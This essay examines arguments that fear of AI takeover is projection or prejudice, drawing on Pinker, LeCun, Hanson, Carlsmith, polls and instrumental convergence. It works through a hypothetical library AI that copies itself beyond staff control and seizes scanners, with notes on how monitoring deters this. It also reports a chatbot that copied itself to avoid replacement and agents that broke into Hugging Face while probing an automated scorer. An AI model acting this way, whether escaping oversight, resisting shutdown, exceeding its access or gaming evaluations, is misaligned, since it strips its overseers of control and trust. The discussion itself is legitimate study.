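Cave and colleagues asked respondents about "obsolescence", the idea that people might rely too much on machines, which could replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. This concerned 51% of respondents, and 35% thought it likely. An "uprising" concerned 45%, and 30% thought it likely, but the statement they were given was only that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". It did not mention revolt or deaths, and 7% found the idea exciting.

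The figures suggest that many Britons disliked the idea of more powerful machines even without being told that the machines would be hostile. The figures do not show whether the same people worried about obsolescence, and the survey had no statement about extermination. In the survey, 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. Asked why, some said that companies would go ahead regardless, or that politicians and scientists never listen to the public. On Pettit's view, those people already had a complaint about other people holding power they could not contest.

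Psychologists have also tried to measure fear of AI with standard questionnaires, but these can fail to distinguish between feared outcomes. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, criticise an earlier four-question measure that combined fear of robots making their own decisions with fear of robots replacing workers. The four factors in their own scale are recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making, which describe what AI does rather than what people might lose because of it.

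The scale still gives a useful clue about fear of domination. Kieslich and colleagues asked 891 mostly well-educated Germans how threatening AI would be in lending, hiring or medical treatment, from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"). Ratings averaged about 3.1 for loans, 3.2 for hiring and 2.4 for medicine when the AI recommended a course of action, and 4.0, 4.3 and 3.8 when it made the decision itself. People saw a much greater threat when no human had the final say, even in medicine, where AI advice worried them fairly little.

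This could reflect a wish for someone who can overrule the machine, which would fit the fear of domination. Or people may expect more mistakes if no doctor checks the treatment. Respondents would not have had full control even if a human made the decision, since a banker can also refuse a loan without asking the applicant. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling everyone that the AI makes no more errors than a person, and telling only half of them that they can appeal.

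### The fears in *R.U.R.* and in the news

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", combines all three outcomes. A factory sells artificial people called Robots as cheap workers, and its director promises that they will free everyone from labour. Human workers lose their jobs, governments arm Robots as soldiers, and people stop having children. Humanity is already dying out from comfort and neglect when the Robots rebel.

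A Robot named Radius says he wants to be the master of people, but the rebels kill nearly everyone instead. They spare a builder named Alquist because he works with his hands as they do. They then discover that they cannot make more Robots because someone has burned the only instructions, so they order Alquist to work out the method again. Alquist, the last man alive, is the only person they have a reason to enslave, because they need his help.

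News coverage has treated these fears more separately. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They paid people online to read more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and mark any hopes and concerns. The list of concerns included lost jobs, military uses and loss of control.

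By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times its 1980s level. Worries about jobs also rose sharply in the later years. Throughout the period, the newspaper's coverage of AI was optimistic two to three times as often as it was pessimistic, even as fear of takeover grew.

The trend in concern about loss of control is based on only 231 mentions over 30 years. A paragraph counted as a mention if even one of its three readers marked the concern. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule for concern about military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, but they identified those comments with software trained on the newspaper paragraphs, so the software could have repeated some of the same mistakes.

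Their examples of loss of control included Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that tries to wipe out humanity, and *Ex Machina*, a film about an android that deceives two men to escape captivity. The category therefore included both machines that exterminate people and machines that only escape human control, and the rise in the figures could have come from either.

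## The argument that fear of AI takeover projects human motives onto machines

Skynet and the android in *Ex Machina* both turn on the people who could switch them off. Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, observes that many science-fiction nightmares involve a machine with a humanlike drive to survive. Critics of the fear of AI takeover say that people who worry about real machines are making the scriptwriters' mistake. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

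1. Humans evolved to fear clever rivals and strangers.
2. People therefore imagine intelligent machines with a drive to dominate.
3. Intelligence does not bring that drive with it.
4. So the fear of a takeover is unfounded.

### Who makes the argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in a 2015 essay for the website Edge and again in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who predict an AI dystopia project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. He cites women as an example of an advanced intelligence with no urge to conquer. Intelligence and ambition often go together in people, he argues, because human intelligence evolved in a competitive species, but a designer could build intelligence without ambition.

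In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. They say that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

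Zador and LeCun suggest that if humans had descended from elephants or orangutans, they might not link intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight for dominance, but over mates, and Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The Quillette essay that compared fear of AI with fear of aliens tries to explain where the mistake comes from. *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017), a reply in the same magazine, names the essay's author as the evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint. Clint argues that before courts and police existed, strangers were so dangerous that natural selection would have favoured people who grew wary at the sight of a footprint or an abandoned camp. The tracks of twenty people would have alarmed them more than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon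 more than a fishing pole.

Clint thinks people now react the same way to any unfamiliar mind, including a ghost's. Most ghost stories assume that dying turns a normal person into a killer, though there is no obvious reason why it should. He expects AI to be more like dogs, which people bred to be clever and tame. His account of distrust overlaps with the economist Robin Hanson's charge that fear of AI is prejudice against a different kind of mind, but Clint also says people wrongly imagine that AI wants what humans want.

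The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang traces the projected motives to business instead of evolution. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that destroys civilisation to pick more strawberries. In a passage that Kottke quotes, Chiang says this machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could. He argues that a superintelligence could just as easily be a kind genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems, but that Silicon Valley imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what it knows.

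Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related charge about the autumn 2026 public debate over extinction. It says technology leaders' warnings flatter the leaders themselves by implying that AI is dangerous because it is the product of their special genius.

### LeCun and Pinker in 2026

LeCun has not softened his view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, or about the year's incidents with AI agents, which he blames on poor oversight and badly designed test environments. Park (2026), of the Korean news site inews24, reports that he said in Seoul the same month that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly.

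Pinker set out four arguments in a recent open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. The first is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level.

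These recent arguments are mostly about what machines can do, while the projection argument is about what they would want. A machine that is too weak to take over this year may be strong enough in ten years, but if machines never had a reason to seek control, people could relax however capable the machines became.

### Whether people imagine machines that want to rule

The claim that humans evolved to fear clever strangers is plausible, but Clint supports it mainly with a story about what natural selection would have favoured. Strangers were also trading partners and possible mates, so selection could also have favoured curiosity. The polls do not fit his account neatly, because Americans worry much more about extinction by AI than by aliens, even though aliens would be stranger than any machine built on Earth. Clint could reply that AI already exists, whereas aliens may never come.

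It is also unclear whether most people who fear AI picture a machine with human ambitions. In Dong and colleagues' survey, people who expected AI to have more human traits were no more afraid of it, and in Grundke and colleagues' experiments, people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise were no more uneasy. But neither team asked participants whether they thought a machine would crave power. Researchers could find out fairly easily by asking people who fear a takeover why a machine would attempt one.

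The projection argument applies much better to films than to the best-known written warnings, such as Hawking's flooded anthill and Bostrom's paperclip machine, in which nobody wants to rule.

### Intelligence without ambition

Bostrom agrees with Pinker and LeCun that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Under his "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He treats this as a reason to worry, because a very capable machine might have no human kindness either.

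To show that the fear is unfounded, the critics therefore also need to show that nothing besides a wish to dominate would lead a machine to take control. This is hard to show. Orangutans, for example, have lost much of their forest to palm oil planters who wanted the land and had no wish to dominate the animals.

Machines might also acquire something like human motives without evolving as animals did. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes the optimists' view that aliens might threaten people because they would have evolved, but that an intelligence we created would not be a threat. Dan Hendrycks challenges this kind of view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that competition between companies and between AI systems could act as natural selection and favour systems that gather resources and avoid shutdown. One could reply that people can select for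 tameness, as breeders did with Clint's dogs, but this works only as long as people do the choosing and can tell which systems are tame.

Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people who want power. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk raises the idea that AI systems could learn how to behave from stories about AI taking over the world. His guest, the technologist Jerry Kaplan, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction. If Mounk's suggestion is right, the stories Kaplan blames for an imaginary danger could also help create a real one.

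### How a harmless goal could lead to seeking power

The best-known reply to the projection argument is that many different aims would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and keep operating, even if it had no human motives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom did so later. Acquiring resources and continuing to operate are instrumental goals, meaning they serve as means to something else. People with very different plans for their lives nearly all find money useful, and Bostrom expects machines with different aims to share some instrumental goals in a similar way. He calls this instrumental convergence.

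Suppose a library gives an AI system a single objective, which is to scan as many books as possible in the next 100 days. It can scan 1,000 a day. This evening the staff will decide whether to switch it off and use its computer for something else, and the system puts the chance of that at 20%. If it simply gets on with the job, it will scan 1,000 books today and may or may not scan the rest:

expected books = (0.8 × 100,000) + (0.2 × 1,000) = 80,200

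It could instead spend today copying itself to a computer that the staff do not control, or spend two days copying itself and taking over nine more scanners. For now, we assume that both plans are certain to work.

| Plan | Days left for scanning | Expected books |
|---|---|---|
| Scan books and let the staff decide | 100, or 1 if they switch it off | 80,200 |
| Copy itself elsewhere, then scan | 99 | 99,000 |
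| Copy itself, take over nine more scanners, then scan | 98 | 980,000 |

A library's AI system that chose whichever plan scanned the most books would escape from the staff and seize extra scanners. It could do this without wanting to rule anyone or fearing death. It would avoid being switched off only because it cannot scan books while it is off. If the library had asked it to translate poems or sort photographs instead, the same plan would probably still work best.

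### Objections to the instrumental argument

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument misunderstands how intelligence works. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she says that a person fetching someone a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources so that nobody can stop them.

People don't do this partly because fetching coffee is a small task. If the library wanted only 500 books, the system would finish by the middle of the day, before the staff decided anything, and would gain nothing by escaping. People also care about many things besides the coffee, such as staying out of prison. Developers could likewise give machines limited tasks and a wider range of values. Bostrom doubts that limited tasks would be enough, because a machine that had to make exactly a million paperclips might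 keep using resources to check its count.

LeCun made a similar objection in a public exchange with Stuart Russell in 2019. He said designers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that companies already give their systems bad objectives, as Facebook did when it maximised clicks. LeCun had pointed out that Facebook changed the objective once the problem became clear. That change is good evidence that people correct mistakes while they still control the system, but the library's staff could not correct a copy that had escaped.

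Seeking power also carries risks that the table ignores. Suppose the staff would switch the system off immediately if they caught it copying itself, before it had scanned anything. Copying would then be the better plan only if the chance of getting caught was below about 19%. Good monitoring could make obedience the best plan even for a system that cared only about books, but this protection would weaken if the system got better at hiding what it was doing.

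The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects the idea that survival could be only a means to an end. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body that it constantly had to maintain. Such a machine would put its own existence before any task. This is a serious objection to the claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, that chatbots "want to survive like we do." It is a much weaker objection to the library example, in which the system need not care about existing and only has to pick the plan with the highest number.

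The hardest question for the instrumental argument is probably whether real AI systems choose plans in this way. Omohundro and Bostrom describe a machine that consistently pursues a fixed objective over a long time. A system trained on a huge range of human writing may instead have a loose collection of habits, some of which would stop it from stealing a scanner. The argument shows that control would be useful to many kinds of agent, but not how often training produces an agent that would try to seize it.

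Experiments have not settled this. Quanta Magazine describes a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server after reading that the company was about to replace it. Hinton presented this as evidence that the chatbot did not want to be shut down. But the researchers had told it to achieve its long-term goal at all costs, and an email in the test explained how it might copy itself, so the result is poor evidence of a spontaneous will to live. It better fits Omohundro's prediction, since the chatbot's instructions concerned renewable energy and copying itself was a way to carry them out.

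### What the Hugging Face incident suggests about motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in is evidence from outside a staged scenario. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, rather than to steal the answers.

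If that is right, AI agents did something harmful and unauthorised to achieve a narrow aim, without needing a human-like urge to dominate. LeCun gave a similar explanation when he told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. He disagrees with people who fear a takeover more about how easily better design would prevent such behaviour.

The incident does not show that the agents wanted lasting control over anything. Their reasons may not have been purely instrumental either. Cotra, one of the investigators, says in the personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks. METR also warns that it had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

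### Projection can also reassure

If people tend to see themselves in machines, they could be too calm as well as too frightened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, has long argued that anthropomorphism misleads people in both directions. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he takes an example from biology. Some biologists once believed that animals would have fewer young so that their group would not run out of food. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested selection for small groups by repeatedly breeding flour beetles from the groups with the fewest members. The beetles evolved to eat more of one another's eggs and larvae.

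The biologists had expected the solution a considerate person would choose. Someone who gives a machine a goal could make the same mistake by assuming it will rule out methods no decent person would consider. People may also expect a very intelligent machine to be kind because the wisest people they know are kind. Clint's comparison with dogs could encourage similar assumptions, because breeders had thousands of years to make dogs tame and could see which ones bit.

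### Rao's charge of hyperanthropomorphism

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that fears specific to AI are too confused to be either true or false. He defines hyperanthropomorphic projection as attributing to AI "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves, such as consciousness, intentionality and general intelligence, without a proper theory of those traits. In his example, people who can think two moves ahead imagine a mind that thinks thirty moves ahead and call it superintelligent, although a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

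Rao thinks a machine would have to meet two conditions before it made sense to fear it differently from other technologies. There must be something it is like to be the machine, which is how philosophers often describe conscious experience, and that experience must involve a stronger connection with reality than humans have. He is willing to imagine a computer that meets the first condition, but he thinks the AI systems people are actually building do not. He still acknowledges ordinary engineering risks, such as killer drones and trading programs that lose billions.

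The demand for consciousness seems too strict. A chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it experiences anything, and the library system could likewise take over the scanners. Rao has a better point about extrapolation, because skill at a board game is weak evidence of skill at politics or war. People who fear a takeover can answer this by naming the abilities that worry them, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, and asking whether machines could become better at these than the people trying to stop them.

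### Supersized machines

A vague term can still refer to something real. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make this point in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody dated April Fools' Day in which they pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of their seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight or volume.

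Another argument is aimed at the idea that evolution explains away the fear of AI. In this argument, our ancestors had good reason to fear very large people, who could attack them or steal their mates, so it is no surprise that many people, especially "alpha males" in Silicon Valley, now fear large machines. The conclusion is that the belief that such machines are possible really comes from evolution rather than logic or evidence, so "we can safely assume this belief to be false."

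The parody works because everyone has seen a crane and knows that cranes would exist even if the evolutionary story were entirely true. Rejecting a claim because of what led people to believe it is called the genetic fallacy, and anyone who says that a takeover will not happen because evolution made people afraid of clever strangers commits it. However, the parody does not show that a takeover is likely, since nobody can point to a takeover as they can to a crane.

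Chiang's argument has a similar weakness, because a dangerous AI could resemble a ruthless company and still be possible. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply on Alexander's blog, compares the argument to saying that because fusion power plants resemble stars, stars are the real fusion power plants and the future will never contain fusion power. Companies might even be evidence that something without evolved instincts can pursue growth relentlessly, although people with such instincts run them.

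Chiang's comparison is more useful as a warning about how companies will use AI. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his later view that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use it. That view fits the polls in which people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

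### When a debunking argument succeeds

A careful debunking argument does not claim that the belief is false. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its usual form in 2011, which is roughly this:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth, so it could easily have produced the belief even if the belief were false.
3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief, unless they have other reasons for it.

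Suppose a woman alone in an old house hears a creak and feels sure that somebody has broken in. She then remembers that the floor creaks every night when the heating goes off, and that people readily imagine intruders when they are alone in the dark. If the creak was her only evidence, she should stop believing there is a burglar. But if she finds the back door forced open, it no longer matters why the creak frightened her.

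Someone who expects a takeover only because *The Terminator* made it seem real is in the same position as the woman before she checks the door. A debunking argument should persuade them to give up the belief, but it will not persuade someone who relies on the library example, because a critic would have to find something wrong with the example itself. The psychologist Berent accepts this limit in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020). She traces the story of robot rebellion to a principle of human thought, but says that her explanation does not prove a rebellion impossible.

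Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation or pollution would destroy civilisation, and looks for a common explanation of why people believe them. It similarly cautions that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. The failed predictions are a reason to be sceptical of the next one, but a weaker reason than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

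Debunking can also weaken more carefully reasoned fears without refuting them. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so even a good argument for expecting one relies on judgments of plausibility, such as how closely a real AI system would resemble the one in the library. If an evolved wariness of strangers makes hostile outcomes feel more plausible than they are, people should be less confident in those judgments.

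The same caution applies to people who feel no fear. LeCun told Forlini that many people who work in AI safety have an agenda to push, but he runs an AI company, so they could say the same about him. Neither accusation would help anyone predict what a machine would do.

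## The argument that fear of AI is prejudice against a different kind of mind

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear an AI takeover treat machines as hostile foreigners. He calls this "othering", which means treating a group as threatening because it is different, without evidence that the difference is dangerous. Pinker and LeCun, by contrast, think these people imagine machines as too human, with an appetite for power.

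Hanson made this argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He argues that when people "other" a group, they unite against it and refuse to trade or negotiate with its members as they would with one another. He attributes the othering of AI partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to fear of change, which grows when people know little about what is coming.

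Evidence on whether people fear AI for being different is mixed. In the survey of 20 countries, people were slightly more afraid of AI doing a job when they thought it lacked the human traits the job needs, as Hanson would expect. But the students who rated pictures of robots expected more damage to human identity from the robots that looked more human. Even a fear that began as prejudice could be correct, so Hanson also has to show that AIs will be no more dangerous than people.

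### Why Hanson expects AIs to behave like people

Companies will want AIs to fill roles shaped for humans, so Hanson expects them to build systems that think and act roughly as humans do. He admits that such systems might act strangely in unfamiliar situations, or deceive people when they can get away with it. But humans do the same, and organisations deal with it by testing people and watching them more closely when circumstances change. A company and its customers are usually the ones harmed when its AI misbehaves, so they have a reason to catch faults early.

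This assumes that companies can at least roughly choose their systems' values. Readers who discussed *What are reasonable AI fears?* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether they can. One thought current technology was nowhere near capable of it. Another replied that GPT-4 behaved much better after developers trained it on human feedback. That improvement shows only that developers can change how a system behaves in ordinary use.

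Hanson points out that working adults could band together, kill everyone who has retired and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and social disapproval, and because they worry that one successful grab would encourage another, in which the first winners might be the victims, though many people would point to compassion. Both of Hanson's reasons could restrain even an AI that cared nothing for people. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he similarly credits law and competition, rather than humans' partiality to one another, with keeping the peace.

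He does think AIs might revolt if people enslaved them, and he proposes freeing any that could resent being enslaved. He argues that this would cost their owners little, because AIs would be so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to what they needed to keep running. In his view, the main danger of a slave revolt comes from people being too frightened to free AIs. A few months later he went further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), calling AIs our descendants and arguing that they should choose for themselves what they become.

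His remaining argument is about humans. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he makes three assumptions:

1. Culture can change people's values and behaviour a great deal.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, people's descendants will soon have very different values, with or without AI. Some people alive now might live alongside more powerful descendants who disagree with them about almost everything. Hanson asks why anyone should fear AIs with strange values so much more than humans with strange values.

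The third assumption matters most for that comparison. If change continued at its present speed, human values might drift just as far, but it would take so many generations that nobody alive today would meet the people who held the new values.

Hanson accepts that the case is different if a single AI suddenly finds a way to improve itself, overpowers everyone and acquires new goals along the way. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, he puts the probability of this scenario at much less than one percent. It requires a sudden breakthrough that improves nearly every ability and stays secret within one project, and he says each of those features is rare. The AI's owners would also have to miss radical changes in a valuable system they were monitoring closely.

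### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who discussed the second species argument, answered Hanson in January 2024. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge roughly like this:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
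2. Neither belief is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith first clarifies what the people Hanson criticises believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others like him object to what a machine mind might do, not to its being made of silicon, and they are generally willing to care about the welfare of a machine that can feel.

Carlsmith then argues that some differences warrant fear. If most people dislike murder and Bob does not, parents are right to worry when Bob gains power, and often right to try to control him. He acknowledges that people have a long history of mistaking harmless strangers for murderers. Anyone who feels this kind of fear should therefore check carefully whether it is justified, though tolerance does not require ignoring evidence that someone is dangerous.

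Opponents of racism and similar prejudices usually appeal to something that everyone shares, such as being a person or being able to suffer. They still draw a line somewhere, because people need to explain why they may own a laptop but not a slave. Showing that someone treats AIs differently is therefore not enough to establish prejudice. The critic must also show that the differences between AIs and people are irrelevant, so the argument depends on its second premise.

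Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have human values because companies will train them for human jobs. A spy can work as an excellent secretary for years, because the job rewards good work whatever her motives. Training that rewards an AI for polite letters and accurate accounts could likewise produce a system that values honesty, or one that has merely learned what its employers like. The two systems might behave identically until they had an opportunity that secretaries don't have, such as a chance to take power.

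Hanson could answer that companies already cope with spies without knowing what every employee wants. They limit what each person can do alone and call the police when someone breaks the law. Carlsmith thinks such legal restraints might fail once AIs held most of the hard power. The workers in Hanson's example leave the retired alone partly because police and courts would stop them. If AI systems ran the police, the army and the power stations, people would depend on those systems to punish theft by AIs.

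In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI would rationally try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. On that assumption, law could restrain even a badly motivated AI as long as the AI expected a takeover to fail. Hanson's examples come from societies in which no group can safely ignore everyone else, so they are good evidence about a world where power remains spread out, but much weaker evidence about one where machines hold most of it.

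### Controlling the values of future people

Carlsmith finds Hanson's argument about future humans more interesting. He doubts that their values would change quite so much, but supposes for the sake of argument that they would change enough to make the world they built worthless by today's standards. Someone who cared about the future would then have a reason to influence future humans as well as AI, so the comparison gives them no reason to worry less about either.

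Hanson asks whether people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not manage to lock in the values of later generations. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost any being is glad nobody replaced it with a different one. Creatures that wanted to maximize suffering would also be glad that nobody had interfered with their creation.

He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they fully understood how things turned out. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson, however, thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. On that view, the Greeks might be horrified by the modern world even after careful thought, and their example would be a strange reason to let values drift.

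Carlsmith nevertheless concedes that trying to control the values of future beings should make people uncomfortable, and says he feels this discomfort himself. Hanson calls such control brainwashing, which Carlsmith thinks is often the wrong word. If someone diverts a rolling boulder so that it presses a button that creates Bill instead of one that creates Sally, they haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But he notes that in current AI training, developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists, so the worry about brainwashing is more serious there.

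In a later essay, Carlsmith shows how a common reason for fearing AI could lead to fear of almost everyone. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong version of them could create a world with almost nothing worthwhile in it. But people's values also differ. Carlsmith compares, for example, people who want as much happiness as possible with people who only want to minimise suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, such as giving to charity, but with total power the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

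If small differences in values were always disastrous, each person would have to distrust everyone else with control of the future, and perhaps even themselves after reading a book that changed their mind. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many humans would use that control far better than a machine that wanted only paperclips. He suggests being wary of judging any agent, human or machine, by how good the universe would be if that agent controlled all of it.

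### Hanson's argument in 2025 and 2026

Hanson repeated the charge when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that training a mind reveals little about what it will want once it is more powerful and its circumstances have changed. For example, evolution shaped human appetites, but nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that the same argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. If the argument shows that powerful AIs will kill people, he says, it also shows that powerful future humans will kill anyone weaker.

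Some people told Hanson that AIs would change faster than humans and have more malleable desires. He replied that human culture also changes quickly and makes people's desires quite malleable.

When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for ice cream was predictable after all. Animals need a way to detect useful things such as calories, and a simple detector will respond to anything new that resembles them closely enough. Developers might be able to predict and prevent similar mistakes in AI systems. Erich Grunewald answered that this does not explain poetry, chess or monasticism. In his view, Lieder's account can predict that training will go wrong, but not most of the ways it will do so.

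If Lieder is right, the book's argument is too pessimistic about AIs. If Grunewald is right, Hanson can still say that human descendants are unpredictable too. But some unpredictable changes can lead further from present values than others. People in ten generations would probably still have human bodies, need food and raise children, whereas an AI starts with none of these traits. Carlsmith accepts that these shared features matter but warns that nobody has shown they are enough to keep human values close together.

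Hanson's comparison also combines the fear of being killed with the fear that the world will become strange, and people can hold one without the other. A woman can dislike her grandchildren's values without worrying that they will kill her. Hanson asks readers how sure they are that future humans would never turn on older generations, and some societies have treated their old people terribly. Still, a society whose values change usually lets its older members die of old age.

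### Whether AIs would unite against humans

The word "takeover" suggests two sides, AIs and humans. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it missed an important part of Hanson's charge, which is that people who fear AIs assume the AIs will all act together. Clever people could in principle join forces to defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group. AIs might have just as little reason to side with one another against humans.

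The commenter criticises a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the name "Alex" both for one copy of an AI model and for the whole alliance of copies. If copies can disagree, a violent plan becomes much harder to organise, because every AI that hears about it might report it. An AI trained to catch other AIs' deception would also have no special reason to protect them.

A simple calculation shows why the number of conspirators matters. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 95% chance of keeping the plan secret, the chance that all of them would is:

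0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

So the plan would almost certainly leak. But copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently. If they all reasoned identically from the same information, one copy's silence would mean that the others were silent too, and the chance of them all staying silent would remain 95%. The commenter's comparison with clever people therefore fits AIs trained by different companies for different purposes better than it fits thousands of copies of the same system.

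Cotra's account of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI agents can cooperate without any obvious shared interest. But this happened in one unusual test, and nothing suggests the agents saw themselves as AIs in a struggle against humans.

Another commenter answered that the coalition argument depends on many of the AIs being reliably on humanity's side. Without such AIs, there might be no single coalition, but the result for humans could be effectively the same as if there were one. Britain and France fought each other repeatedly in North America, but Native Americans still lost most of their land. Rival AI systems that wanted the same energy and land might likewise ignore human claims to both.

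People could also lose their position without a war, through what Kulveit and colleagues describe as gradual disempowerment. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode in the process. Hanson also thinks AIs might gradually become richer than humans and take over running civilisation, but he objects to calling this unacceptable if they earn that position under the rules people follow now. He hopes humans could retire on their investments, but admits that such hopes are "far from assured" if values change very quickly.

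The coalition argument is therefore a good objection to stories in which all AIs turn on humans at once. It gives much less reason to expect that any AI would protect human property once humans could no longer do so themselves.

### How a few people could seize power with AI

Polls suggest that fear of AI is more than a preference for humans, since Americans worry a great deal about other people using AI for control. If the fear were only that preference, people who felt it should be much less troubled by the idea of a small group of humans ruling forever. Researchers have also begun to study how such a group might come to power.

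*AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and breaking into computers. It identifies three risks: leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and the report warns that even an established democracy could fall.

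The first risk, if it came about, would remove an old restraint on tyrants. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or leak documents. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient machines would not have to worry about refusals, resignations or leaks.

### Whether human rule would be better

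Davidson (2025), in a rough research note titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that rule by an AI would be less bad. He first compares ordinary AIs with ordinary humans. He says that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AIs for being helpful and honest and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. He therefore expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a person picked at random.

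But the ruler would be an AI that had seized power, not one chosen at random. Davidson explains why such an AI could be a worse ruler than a human who had seized power, even if AIs have better values on average. People know roughly how much human values vary, but they know much less about the values of future AIs, which could be excellent or very strange. If only agents with bad values seize power, the group with the wider range of values could produce worse rulers.

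Some invented numbers show how this works. Each agent gets a score for how good its values are, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and anyone who scores below −2 seizes power if they can. The average score of those who seize power is:

average = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (−2 − μ) / σ

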